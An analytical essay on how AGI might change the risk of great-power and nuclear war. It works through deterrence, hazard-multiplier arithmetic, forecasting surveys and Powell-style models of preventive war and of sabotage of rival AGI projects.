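A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment. That involves thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody can rehearse it. Suppose there are 200 weapons to destroy and each attack independently works 99% of the time. The chance of destroying them all is 13%. If each attack works 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to 82%, which still leaves an 18% risk of retaliation. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further with decoys, random movements and command systems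 that are cut off from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because a rival could smuggle bombs into the country much as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon illustrates this with North Korea, whose economy is minuscule next to those of the United States, China or South Korea, but whose nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. Similarly, a country that grew enormously rich through AGI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

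Most of this argument removes a reason to expect more war without giving a reason to expect less. Fearon does suggest two modest effects that could make war less likely. AGI would probably favour the defender in conventional fighting, because attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. And if neither side could be sure that its systems were free of hostile code, starting any complicated operation would be riskier. Rendall and colleagues see the same hidden code as a danger, because a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems. The disagreement is over whether leaders would allow for sabotage they can't see.

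Fearon also accepts that AGI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and that doubts about nuclear retaliation could set off a dangerous arms race. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if such a strike could never work. They also suggest that people judging what superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The second reply is weaker because it gives no more reason to think deterrence would fail than to think it would hold.

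The more worrying possibility is that countermeasures work but arrive late. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up research on detecting submarines tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines goes on its first deployment. Navies could test how close this is by trying to track their own submarines, though the public would probably never see the results. If navies could follow most of their submarines for weeks at a time, Fearon's case would be much weaker.

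### Errors of judgement

AI might be less prone to mistakes than leaders under stress. Kreps hopes that AGI will serve as "cognitive infrastructure", a system that simulates how a crisis might unfold and warns leaders about consequences they had missed. For example, it might trace how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics. Governments and companies would each run their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present the results.

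In Fearon's bargaining model, such forecasts could help prevent war even if they were wrong, because the two sides' estimates of who would win only need to be close enough to each other to leave room for a deal. If similar systems gave Washington and Beijing the same mistaken forecast of a war over Taiwan, the two governments could still use it to reach a settlement. But if both systems underestimated how easily a blockade would escalate, that shared error could lead to war.

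Fearon argues that people would struggle to tell whether AGI's predictions were better than the old ones or highly misleading, because there are no real test data for the military events that matter most. This seems a serious problem for shared simulations, since leaders would have to trust them most in situations that nobody had seen before.

Rendall and colleagues describe a crisis in which leaders face huge streams of AI-generated data and have little time to decide, while rivals or third parties use AI to deceive them. AI systems also pick up biases from human data, and clever adversaries can manipulate them. Rendall and colleagues also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to expect rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban Missile Crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Kreps acknowledges that even rare errors could build up over several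 steps of a decision. She wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when one goes wrong.

The Cold War record can support either answer. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies how great powers might get drawn into wars between smaller forces they back, attributes the absence of a direct superpower war to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a high risk. The superpowers had communication channels built up over decades, hours to make decisions, and some distance from the forces they supported. AI could shorten the time for decisions and, by making intelligence easier to share, draw the great powers further into these wars. The paper considers this path "somewhat likely" to raise the risk of great-power war but leaves open whether AI might help crisis management as much as it harms it.

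Experiments could help show whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war. Researchers could give AI advisers to some teams in a simulated crisis but not to others, feed every team some false reports, and see which teams escalate. Past wars are less helpful, because leaders rarely admit which advice they relied on.

### The cost of war

When war is cheaper, smaller errors in judging the odds can start one. In the $100 example, if machines did most of the fighting and the cost fell from $20 to $5 for each side, the limit on the two sides' combined estimates of their chances of winning would drop from 140% to 110%, and two mildly overconfident governments would fight. If the cost rose to $30 each, the limit would be 160%.

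AI might raise the cost of war by making countries so rich that they have much more to lose. Rendall and colleagues report the related hope that economic growth will ease tensions and remove scarcity as a source of conflict. They also note the older idea that uneven growth causes wars by shifting the balance of power. In the bargaining model, the risk of war depends on the cost relative to the prize. If governments think the leader in AI will dominate everyone else, the prize may grow faster than the cost.

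Some of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed worry that AI will make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. A government that loses drones faces fewer grieving families than one that loses soldiers. This probably affects the risk of a first clash more than the risk of a full war between nuclear powers, since drones can't protect cities from nuclear weapons. But it could still make full war more likely, because a full war usually has to begin with a first clash.

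AI could also change whether leaders face consequences for going to war. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that AI might let dictators rule without other people's support, giving them less reason to avoid an unpopular war, but that it could also help citizens hold leaders to account. The forum analysis of prediction services suggests that cheap forecasts could help voters see through a politician's case for war or help the politician manipulate them, depending partly on who controls the data.

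Researchers can already study the first-clash problem by looking at encounters between rival armed forces. If governments send uncrewed aircraft closer to a rival's forces than they send crewed ones, using machines is making them bolder. Some of that extra boldness may be harmless if governments also retaliate less when they lose an uncrewed aircraft.

### When the harms come first

Many of the ways AI could prevent war depend on tools that don't exist yet or that governments don't yet trust. The harms can begin sooner, because a government can fear its rival's AI, or buy cheap drones, without anyone's agreement. According to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, the risk will probably rise, by default, before strong and trusted tools are available. This order seems the most likely, though staff interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some reassurance early.

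The table starts from the illustrative baseline of 0.5% a year. In the second row, AI doubles the yearly hazard for ten years, then cuts it to half the baseline once trusted tools arrive. In the third row, the dangerous period lasts only five years. The fourth row also has a five-year period, but rushing makes each of those years twice as dangerous as in the third. All the AI figures are invented.

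| | War within 10 years | War within 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.9% | 22% |
| 1% a year for ten years, then 0.25% | 9.6% | 18% |
| 1% a year for five years, then 0.25% | 6.1% | 15% |
| 2% a year for five years, then 0.25% | 10.7% | 19% |

In the second row, AI raises the risk of war by almost five percentage points over ten years but lowers it by about four percentage points over fifty years. The increase and decrease cancel out after about thirty years. Two forecasters who agree about the risk in every year could therefore disagree about whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall, if one considers the next decade and the other the next fifty years.

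The last two rows show why the disagreement between Kreps and Miles Brundage matters. Brundage argues in the same collection that racing makes developers cut corners on safety and makes international crises likely. Faster progress lowers the risk if it only shortens the dangerous period, as Kreps hopes, but if it also doubles the danger during that period, rushing is slightly worse than taking the full ten years. Unlike Kreps, *AI takeoff and nuclear war* favours a lasting slowdown if anyone can find a way to achieve one. It warns that a temporary pause could make the period afterwards more explosive, and recommends speeding up the tools that reduce risk.

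The effects can also cancel out within a single year. Suppose the yearly hazard without AI is 0.5%, and AI adds 0.3 percentage points through fear and haste but removes 0.3 through better intelligence and verification. The hazard stays the same, so AI seems not to matter. But if verification failed and the whole benefit disappeared, the hazard would rise to 0.8%, or 7.7% over ten years. If governments kept the benefit and eliminated the harm, it would fall to 0.2%, or 2% over ten years. An estimate of only the net effect would hide most of what governments could gain or lose.

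Not knowing whether AI raises or lowers the risk of war isn't a reason to assume that it has no effect. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a case in which AI is as likely to multiply the yearly risk of all-out war by ten as to divide it by ten. With a baseline of 0.5%, the risk would become either 5% or 0.05%, for an average of about 2.5%, or five times the baseline. The average rises because a low risk can increase by many more percentage points than it can decrease.

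## What happens when AI is treated as a multiplier on a baseline risk?

The simplest way to put a number on AI's effect is to take the yearly hazard of war without AI and multiply it by some factor. If h is the baseline hazard and m is the risk multiplier, then

hazard with AI = m × h

and the earlier formula for the probability of at least one war in n years becomes

1 − (1 − m × h)ⁿ.

With the illustrative baseline of 0.5% a year, a multiplier of 2 raises the annual risk to 1% and the ten-year risk from 4.9% to 9.6%. A multiplier below 1 means AI makes war less likely. Both the baseline and the multiplier can vary over time. For example, an analyst who expects AI to matter little until 2030 and a lot afterwards can use a different multiplier for each year and multiply the yearly chances of peace together as before. Choosing the multiplier is much harder than doing the arithmetic.

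### Why the multiplier belongs on the hazard

Suppose a forecast that leaves out AI puts the chance of war by 2050 at 30%, and an analyst thinks AI quadruples the risk. Multiplying 30% by four gives 120%, which is impossible. Multiplying the hazard, the risk at each moment, avoids this problem. Four times the hazard is roughly equivalent to facing the original risk over four such periods in a row, so the chance of peace is 0.7 to the power of 4, or 24%, and the chance of war is 76%.

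The multiplier can also be applied to the odds. A 30% chance of war means odds of 30 to 70. Quadrupling them gives 120 to 70, which is a 63% chance. For a single year, the two methods nearly agree. A tenfold multiplier raises a 0.5% risk to 5% when applied to the hazard and to 4.8% when applied to the odds. The results diverge over decades, so anyone who publishes a multiplier should say which method they mean. An advantage of using odds is that the result can never exceed 100%, whereas a multiplier above 200 would push even a 0.5% yearly hazard past that limit. The examples here use the hazard because it is easier to extend over many years.

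### Uncertainty about the multiplier

In the tenfold example from *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, uncertainty about the multiplier alone raises the average hazard to five times the baseline. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote the essay, bases the example on an "outside view", a guess from general considerations made before looking at how AI would affect war. He finds even this guess alarming, because a large cut in the risk would be nice to have but a large increase could be catastrophic.

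The average rises only because Cotton-Barratt's guess gives equal odds to multiplying the risk by a given factor and dividing it by that factor. If the guess had instead given equal odds to rises and falls of the same number of percentage points, the average would have stayed at the baseline.

The size of the effect depends on the length of the forecast:

| Period | No AI | Hazard cut tenfold | Hazard raised tenfold | Average of the two cases | Average divided by no-AI risk |
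|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5% | 0.05% | 5% | 2.5% | about 5 |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 0.5% | 40% | 20% | 4.2 |
| 50 years | 22% | 2.5% | 92% | 47% | 2.1 |
| 200 years | 63% | 9.5% | nearly 100% | 55% | 0.9 |

The ratio in the last column shrinks because war in the dangerous case is already 92% likely within fifty years, so extra decades add little, while the no-AI risk keeps rising. Over two centuries, the uncertainty lowers the probability of war because there is an even chance that the world is safe enough for 200 years of peace to be the normal outcome.

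Peace is more likely in the safe case than in the dangerous one, so ten peaceful years would lower the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to 38%, and the expected hazard from 2.5% to 1.9%. After fifty peaceful years, the expected hazard would be about 0.4%, slightly below the baseline. An analyst therefore shouldn't put the initial expected hazard of 2.5% straight into the formula, because that gives a fifty-year risk of 72% instead of the correct 47%.

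The result also depends heavily on how unsure the analyst is. If AI is equally likely to double or halve the hazard, the average multiplier is 1.25. With a factor of three instead of two, the average is about 1.7; with ten it is about 5, and with a hundred about 50. AI therefore looks more dangerous the less an analyst claims to know, which is a reason to be a little suspicious of the result. The effect is weaker when the probability isn't all placed on the two extremes. If the multiplier follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1 and with a 90% chance of lying between a tenth and ten, its average is 2.7 rather than about 5.

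The tenfold remark is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as an estimate, and Cotton-Barratt uses it that way. He then turns to the causes of war, and says he isn't very confident in any estimate of the absolute risk. He does say it isn't clear to him whether the biggest danger from AI is misaligned systems, permanent totalitarian rule or nuclear war.

### Multipliers from judgement and from history

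Few published sources give a multiplier for AI's effect on great-power war. Writers often say whether AI raises or lowers the risk, but not by how much. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier" for dangers that include great-power conflict and nuclear war, but uses the phrase to mean that such weapons could lead to disaster in several ways. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that an AI arms race between nuclear states would make a nuclear first strike more likely if it got out of control and became military. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang do use a numerical multiplier for instability, as part of a longer chain of conditional probabilities.

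The effects of earlier military technologies, most obviously nuclear weapons, might help estimate AI's multiplier. If nuclear weapons caused all of the supposed fall in the annual risk of great-power war after 1945, from 2% to 0.4%, their multiplier was 0.2.

Eighty years without a great-power war is too short a record to estimate precisely how much nuclear weapons changed the risk, and the growth of trade and international institutions may also have helped keep the peace. Even if nuclear weapons had multiplied the risk by 1.8, there would still have been a 5% chance of eighty years without such a war, so the record doesn't quite rule out that they made one more likely.

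The analyst also has to choose which technology to compare AI to. An analyst who likens AI to reconnaissance satellites, which Early and Gartzke link to fewer deadly disputes, will pick a multiplier below 1, while one who likens it to a weapon that rewards striking first will pick a multiplier above 1. A technology can also have different multipliers for different kinds of conflict. Nuclear weapons may have made the states that have them much more reluctant to let a clash escalate, but those states still have crises and border clashes with each other.

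### Paired forecasts

Forecasters can estimate the probability of war if some development in AI happens, the probability of war if it doesn't, and the probability of the development itself. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the multiplier. For these forecasts to be consistent, the overall probability of war must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the development is to happen or not.

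Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) used this design for nuclear war in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, about the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045. They defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than ten million people within five years. The median expert put the probability at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%.

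Participants then said how their forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030. The median expert would multiply the risk by 2.3 if China invaded Taiwan, although the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1 to 5.5. Some answers were incoherent, such as lowering the risk of catastrophe both if an event happened and if it didn't. The researchers dropped these answers, which made up less than 5% of the forecasts but came from a third of the participants.

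The figure of 2.3 is the risk if China invades divided by the expert's overall forecast, which already allows for an invasion. The median expert put the chance of an invasion at 25%. If we treat these medians as a single person's answers, the risk is 5% overall and 11.5% with an invasion, so it must be about 2.8% without one. The risk with an invasion is therefore about 4 times the risk without one.

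This matters even more for AI, because some developments that worry people are close to certain. If a development has a 90% chance of happening, the forecast risk of war assuming it happens can be at most 1.11 times the overall forecast, however dangerous the development is. Survey designers who want to estimate AI's effect therefore also need to ask for the risk of war if the development doesn't happen, and compare the risk with and without it.

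A conditional forecast also reflects both an event's effects and what the event suggests about its causes. For example, a sudden stop in AI progress might be a sign of a blockade of Taiwan. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their questions about events have this problem. In a second survey, which asked about policies, they told participants to count only the policy's own effects.

The estimated effect of one of those policies is close to an AI multiplier. Under it, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on a way to assess the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, and would suspend the use of high-risk AI there. The median expert thought this would multiply the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 0.8, and the median superforecaster by 0.93. By those estimates, the risk without the agreement is about 1.25 times as high as with it according to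 the experts, and 1.08 times according to the superforecasters. About a fifth of the experts thought the policy would make no difference, and none thought it would increase the risk.

Those numbers are modest, but they exclude most of what people fear, including preventive war over AGI, AI outside nuclear command, and any war that kills fewer than ten million people. They also omit the effect of the lower-risk AI that the agreement would leave in place. So the multiplier for great-power war could be much larger than 1.25, but the survey gives no basis for estimating how much larger.

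An earlier project had most of the inputs for a closer estimate. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reported forecasts from a team of Metaculus's most accurate forecasters. The team gave a 20% chance that the United States would build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. For China the figure was 15%. They also gave a 19% chance that an air or naval incident between the two countries would cause military casualties before 2028.

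The team forecast an incident and American adoption separately, so nobody can tell how much one would affect the other. They needed only one more forecast, the chance of an incident given American adoption. If they had put it at 30% (an invented figure), their other answers would imply a 16% chance without adoption. Adoption would then make the probability of an incident about 1.8 times as high and the yearly hazard about twice as high.

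### What happened when biologists tried it

Researchers have taken this approach further for AI and biological risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, which is a multiplier of five.

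The survey also covered whether safeguards would undo the increase. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if the models were also protected against misuse and companies selling synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. Experts could similarly estimate the risk of war with military AI, and then with the same AI plus inspections or a crisis hotline.

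Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Anyone who stood by their paired answers should then have raised their estimate from around 0.3% towards 1.5%. But in a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts, reported by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, since the later survey had a different mix of participants and a slightly broader definition of an outbreak, and some participants may not have known about the test result. Still, it suggests that people may overstate in advance how much a new capability will raise their risk estimates once it arrives.

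The later survey also checked forecasts against an experiment. A trial randomly gave some of 153 novices access to language models, left the others with only the internet, and counted how many in each group completed three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The median forecaster expected 27% of those with AI to succeed and 12% of those without. The actual rates were 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The virologists' median forecasts of 40% with AI and 30% without were further from the results than the superforecasters' 16% and 8%.

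Knowing how much AI improves a skill isn't enough to estimate how much it raises risk. Parry and colleagues asked participants to imagine a later trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, only a little more than double. Similarly, software that finds targets ten times faster doesn't make war ten times more likely, because governments still have to want a war or get into one by accident.

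Survey designers would also have to decide which AI developments to ask about. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to find questions whose answers would most change their views on whether AI will cause human extinction. They collected 75 questions. Similar interviews with military planners and China specialists might identify the developments that matter most for war, such as AI that can track missile submarines or a visible American lead in AI research.

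### Objections to using one number

A government can't tell from a multiplier alone which policies would reduce the risk, because two analysts can agree on a multiplier of 2 for different reasons. One might fear that China will attack before the United States builds AGI, and would want Washington to reassure Beijing about its intentions. The other might fear that automated warning systems will mistake a military exercise for an attack, and would want slower and more careful use of AI in command systems.

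The usual remedy is to derive the multiplier from a model of the steps involved. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does this for attacks by lone individuals, using historical cases and expert estimates. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan attacks. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, a multiplier of nearly seven. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and see how the estimate changes. Even without a model, a multiplier can show that two people disagree about AI's effect, if they accept the same baseline but their final estimates differ by a factor of ten.

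A deeper problem is that a multiplier makes AI's effect proportional to the risk from other causes. Suppose AI raises the annual risk of war from 0.5% to 1%, and a political settlement over Taiwan then halves the baseline. If AI doubles the baseline, the annual risk falls to 0.5%, or 4.9% over ten years. But if AI adds half a percentage point, because governments fear a rival's AGI whatever happens to Taiwan, the annual risk falls only to 0.75%, or 7.3% over ten years.

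A model can allow for both by adding a separate term to the hazard m × h for wars that AI would cause even between states with little else to fight about. Forecasters could estimate that term by judging how AI affects the risk of war between countries on good terms, where the baseline is close to zero and a multiplier would barely change it.

Multipliers may also overlap. An analyst who allows a factor of 2 for fear of falling behind in AI, 1.5 for faster decisions and 1.5 for cheap drones gets 4.5, but some of the wars caused by fear may be the same ones that faster decisions would cause. The nuclear survey allows a rough test. Multiplying the median expert's effects for all six general policies, including the one on AI, gives 0.35. When the survey asked about all six together, the median expert said 0.5, so the experts apparently expected a good deal of overlap. The superforecasters' separate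 answers multiply to 0.64, but their median for the whole package was 0.58, a slightly larger reduction than multiplying gives. (Medians don't multiply exactly, so small gaps mean little.) It is probably better to ask about the combination directly, since nobody can be sure in advance whether multiplying will overstate or understate the combined effect.

A large multiplier can look harmless when the baseline is near zero. If AI multiplies a hazard of 0.02% a year by fifty, the result is 1%, the same as doubling a hazard of 0.5%. But over ten years, AI adds 9.4 percentage points of risk in the first case and only 4.7 in the second, because the first case started with less risk. Reporting the difference in percentage points alongside the multiplier prevents the confusion.

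Treating AI as a multiplier doesn't help with choosing the baseline, and experts disagree enormously about baselines. The middle half of the nuclear experts' forecasts ran from 1% to 18.5%. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more extreme case from March 2022, when eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying within a month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. That spread is far larger than the difference between an AI multiplier of 1.25 and one of 5.

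## When would a government start a preventive war over AGI?

A government has reason to start a preventive war over AGI when it expects to do better by fighting now than by living with a rival that AGI has made stronger. A single risk multiplier can't show when that is the case. The political scientist Robert Powell traced many wars to large, rapid shifts in power. A two-period example in the style of his models illustrates the choice between fighting now and waiting.

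### Fighting now or declining in peace

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. One of them is declining. It would win a war with probability p now and with a lower probability q later, and a war would cost it c. The winner keeps the prize for good, so fighting now is worth

2p − c

to the declining state. If it stays at peace, the most its rival can offer now is the whole of this period's prize, worth 1. Later the rival will offer no more than the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is q − c, and will offer nothing if that is negative. The best available peace is therefore worth

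1 + (q − c), or just 1 if q − c is negative.

Because of the commitment problem, the rival can't credibly promise a larger share of the second prize to avoid a war now.

With p = 0.7, q = 0.2 and c = 0.1, war is worth 1.3 to the declining state and peace is worth 1.1, so it attacks. If c rises to 0.5, war is worth 0.9 and peace is worth 1, so it doesn't attack.

The cost of war, c, affects this choice only when it is above q. Below q, raising c lowers the value of fighting now and the value of the later peace by the same amount. Above q, any further increase lowers only the value of fighting now. The declining state attacks if 2p − 1 is greater than both q and c.

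| Invented case | p | q | c | War | Best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining state, cheap war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Same state, costlier war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Same state, very costly war | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Weak state about to fall far behind | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Only state with AGI, rival catching up | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

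The weak state in the fourth row stays at peace even though it is about to lose almost everything. In this example, no state with less than an even chance of winning attacks, but that depends on the second period being worth no more than the first. If the rival's lead would last for decades, the second period might be worth 9, making war worth 3.9 to the weak state and peace only 1.35. Japan attacked a much stronger United States in December 1941, a few months after an American oil embargo, partly because its leaders expected their position to keep getting worse.

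A government that expects to catch up within a few years has much less reason to start a preventive war, so it matters a great deal whether an early lead in AGI would last. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes temporary gains from self-reinforcing advantages, and notes that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in letting a leader turn the first into the second.

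### Nuclear weapons and the cost of war

Nuclear weapons raise c. In the two-period example, a cost above 1 rules out war whatever the values of p and q. But a war between nuclear powers might stay conventional, so c depends on how likely the war is to escalate. Suppose a nuclear war would cost the attacker 20, ten times everything at stake over the two periods. The declining state with p = 0.7 and a conventional cost of 0.1 would then attack only if it put the chance of nuclear war below 1.5%. Leaders can't estimate that chance nearly precisely enough.

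The attacker might also hope to destroy its rival's nuclear forces first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory must be to justify such a strike:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the strike itself. With D at 20 and I at 0.1, a 90% chance of success requires a prize worth 2.3, which is more than the whole stake in the example. A 99% chance requires only 0.3. Deterrence therefore holds against a very good first strike and fails against a nearly perfect one.

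The same paper contrasts this with the race to build AGI. It assumes that the winner would completely dominate everyone else, so a state would be no safer for holding back, and no threat like a second strike would deter anyone from racing. If Fearon is right that nuclear retaliation would still be possible after AGI, that assumption is too strong. But even then, the threat of retaliation deters an attack more directly than it deters the research that creates the motive to attack.

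Nuclear weapons also protect the declining state's later share. The simple formula leaves this out because it lets the stronger side take all it can. If a secure arsenal guaranteed the declining state half of the second prize, peace would be worth 1.5, and it wouldn't attack even if war did little damage. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could remove this protection by letting one power disarm another. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead was big enough. If so, the weaker power would still have a working deterrent during those years but would expect to lose it. That would give it a strong motive to act, though its rival's nuclear weapons would make acting as dangerous as ever.

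### Not knowing how far power will shift

The example assumes that both sides know q. Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses to make and may be able to hide. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. When they can't, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Because its rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is arming.

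Suppose a state isn't sure whether its rival has a secret AGI project. With p = 0.7 and c = 0.1, war is worth 1.3. If there is a project, q will be 0.2 and peace is worth 1.1. If there isn't, the balance stays at 0.7 and peace is worth up to 1.6. The state attacks once it thinks a project is more than 60% likely. If its beliefs are well calibrated, almost two in five of the attacks it makes when just above that threshold would be against a rival with no project. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

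Uncertainty about the size of the shift can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than standard models predict. The two-period example shows one way this could happen. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, rather than certain to be 0.2, the value of peace to the declining state rises from 1.1 to 1.15. That state can't end up with less than nothing, so it gains more from a good surprise than it loses from a bad one.

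RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which compares the ways a state might respond to losing the race, concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to act especially powerful, but could also discourage leaders from running great risks over a danger they can't gauge. A government probably needs a fairly specific fear, such as a suspected project in a particular place, before it decides that it must attack now or never, because a general suspicion that AI will matter a lot doesn't give it a target.

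### Burdette and Demelash's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025), is the fullest treatment of preventive war over AGI. It examines the political consequences that rapid progress towards AGI would have, and leaves aside whether that progress will happen. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes the paper's four variables, which correspond fairly closely to the terms of the example.

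The first is the expected shift in the balance of power, or the fall from p to q. Its speed and permanence matter as well as its size. They think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if leaders also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for reaching AGI first. Clark makes the converse point that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up.

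The second variable is how effective the available preventive strategies are. The example assumes that war settles who gets the prize, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This is a practical difficulty for AGI because bombing a data centre leaves the rival state in place. The rival still has its researchers and now has a new grievance, and the attacker may face the same choice a year later.

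The third is what each strategy costs, including retaliation. The fourth is how strongly leaders believe that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including any extreme demands it might make once it is stronger. This belief can lead a state to attack even when the cost of war is high. The declining state with c = 0.5 stays at peace because it can always avoid war in the second period by settling for nothing. If it is sure that its rival will attack anyway, peace is worth only 1 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, while fighting now is worth 0.9, so it attacks. Persuading a rival that you don't intend to destroy it may therefore help prevent war as much as raising the cost of war does.

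Burdette and Demelash apply the variables to three scenarios in which preventive pressure might lead to war. They find that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The revised version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

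The second finding fits the arithmetic, although the usual worry is about a desperate laggard. A state that alone has AGI would have a high p, so it would accept a higher cost, as the last row of the table shows. It would also know that AGI works, while a laggard would have to start a war over a forecast. LawAI, a legal research group, makes a similar argument in a commentary. It says that a single country with AGI could set huge numbers of automated experts to work on missiles, drones and cyberattacks, and might be tempted to launch a war of conquest before its rivals caught up. This would make the period just after an American breakthrough more dangerous for US–China relations than the period just before it.

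A state with such a lead could instead use it to sabotage rival projects quietly, or offer rivals enough of the benefits that they gave up their own projects. If nuclear deterrence held, the state's probability of winning, p, would be high only in wars that never turned nuclear.

Readers could take "low in absolute terms" to mean anything from one in a thousand to one in twenty. Even a low probability could matter. Suppose the chance of a preventive war over AGI were 2% over ten years, a figure invented here, and independent of other causes of war. The illustrative ten-year risk of great-power war would then rise from 4.9% to 6.8%.

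Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about preventive war. They think officials who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They still think an attack is possible, since American leaders risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating rate. They say an early stage of this is arguably visible already, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. Because such a process is gradual, a rival would have no obvious day on which to act. In this framework, leaders' beliefs about AGI affect all four variables.

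### Would states sabotage each other's projects instead?

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect far more preventive action. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe two kinds of military advantage a state could gain from AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it overpower its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn nuclear deterrence, leaving every other state at its mercy.

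"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance in AI before it succeeded, using anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The theory claims both that states would sabotage a dangerous project and that the expectation of sabotage would deter them from starting one.

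Debs and Monteiro's model gives the second claim some support. In the model, the threat of attack deters large shifts in power when rivals can see them coming. Detection doesn't have to be certain. Suppose AGI would be worth 1 to a state, and a rival that discovered the project would wreck it and inflict a loss of 2. The state does better not to start if the chance of discovery is above a third. But the threat has to be believable, and a threat of sabotage is believable only if sabotage is worth the risk to the saboteur.

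A government might find a cyberattack on a rival's AGI project worthwhile even when a missile strike isn't, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a state would lose half a unit of value for each year its rival has AGI, and 20 units in a nuclear war. A missile strike with an even chance of delaying the project by one year gains 0.25 units on average. If it carries a 2% risk of nuclear war, the expected loss is 0.4, so the strike isn't worthwhile. A cyberattack with a 20% chance of causing a three-month delay gains only 0.025, but if its risk of nuclear war is 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.02, so it is slightly better than doing nothing. A government might reasonably repeat the cyberattack many times without ever considering the missile strike, unless it thought missiles could delay the project by several years.

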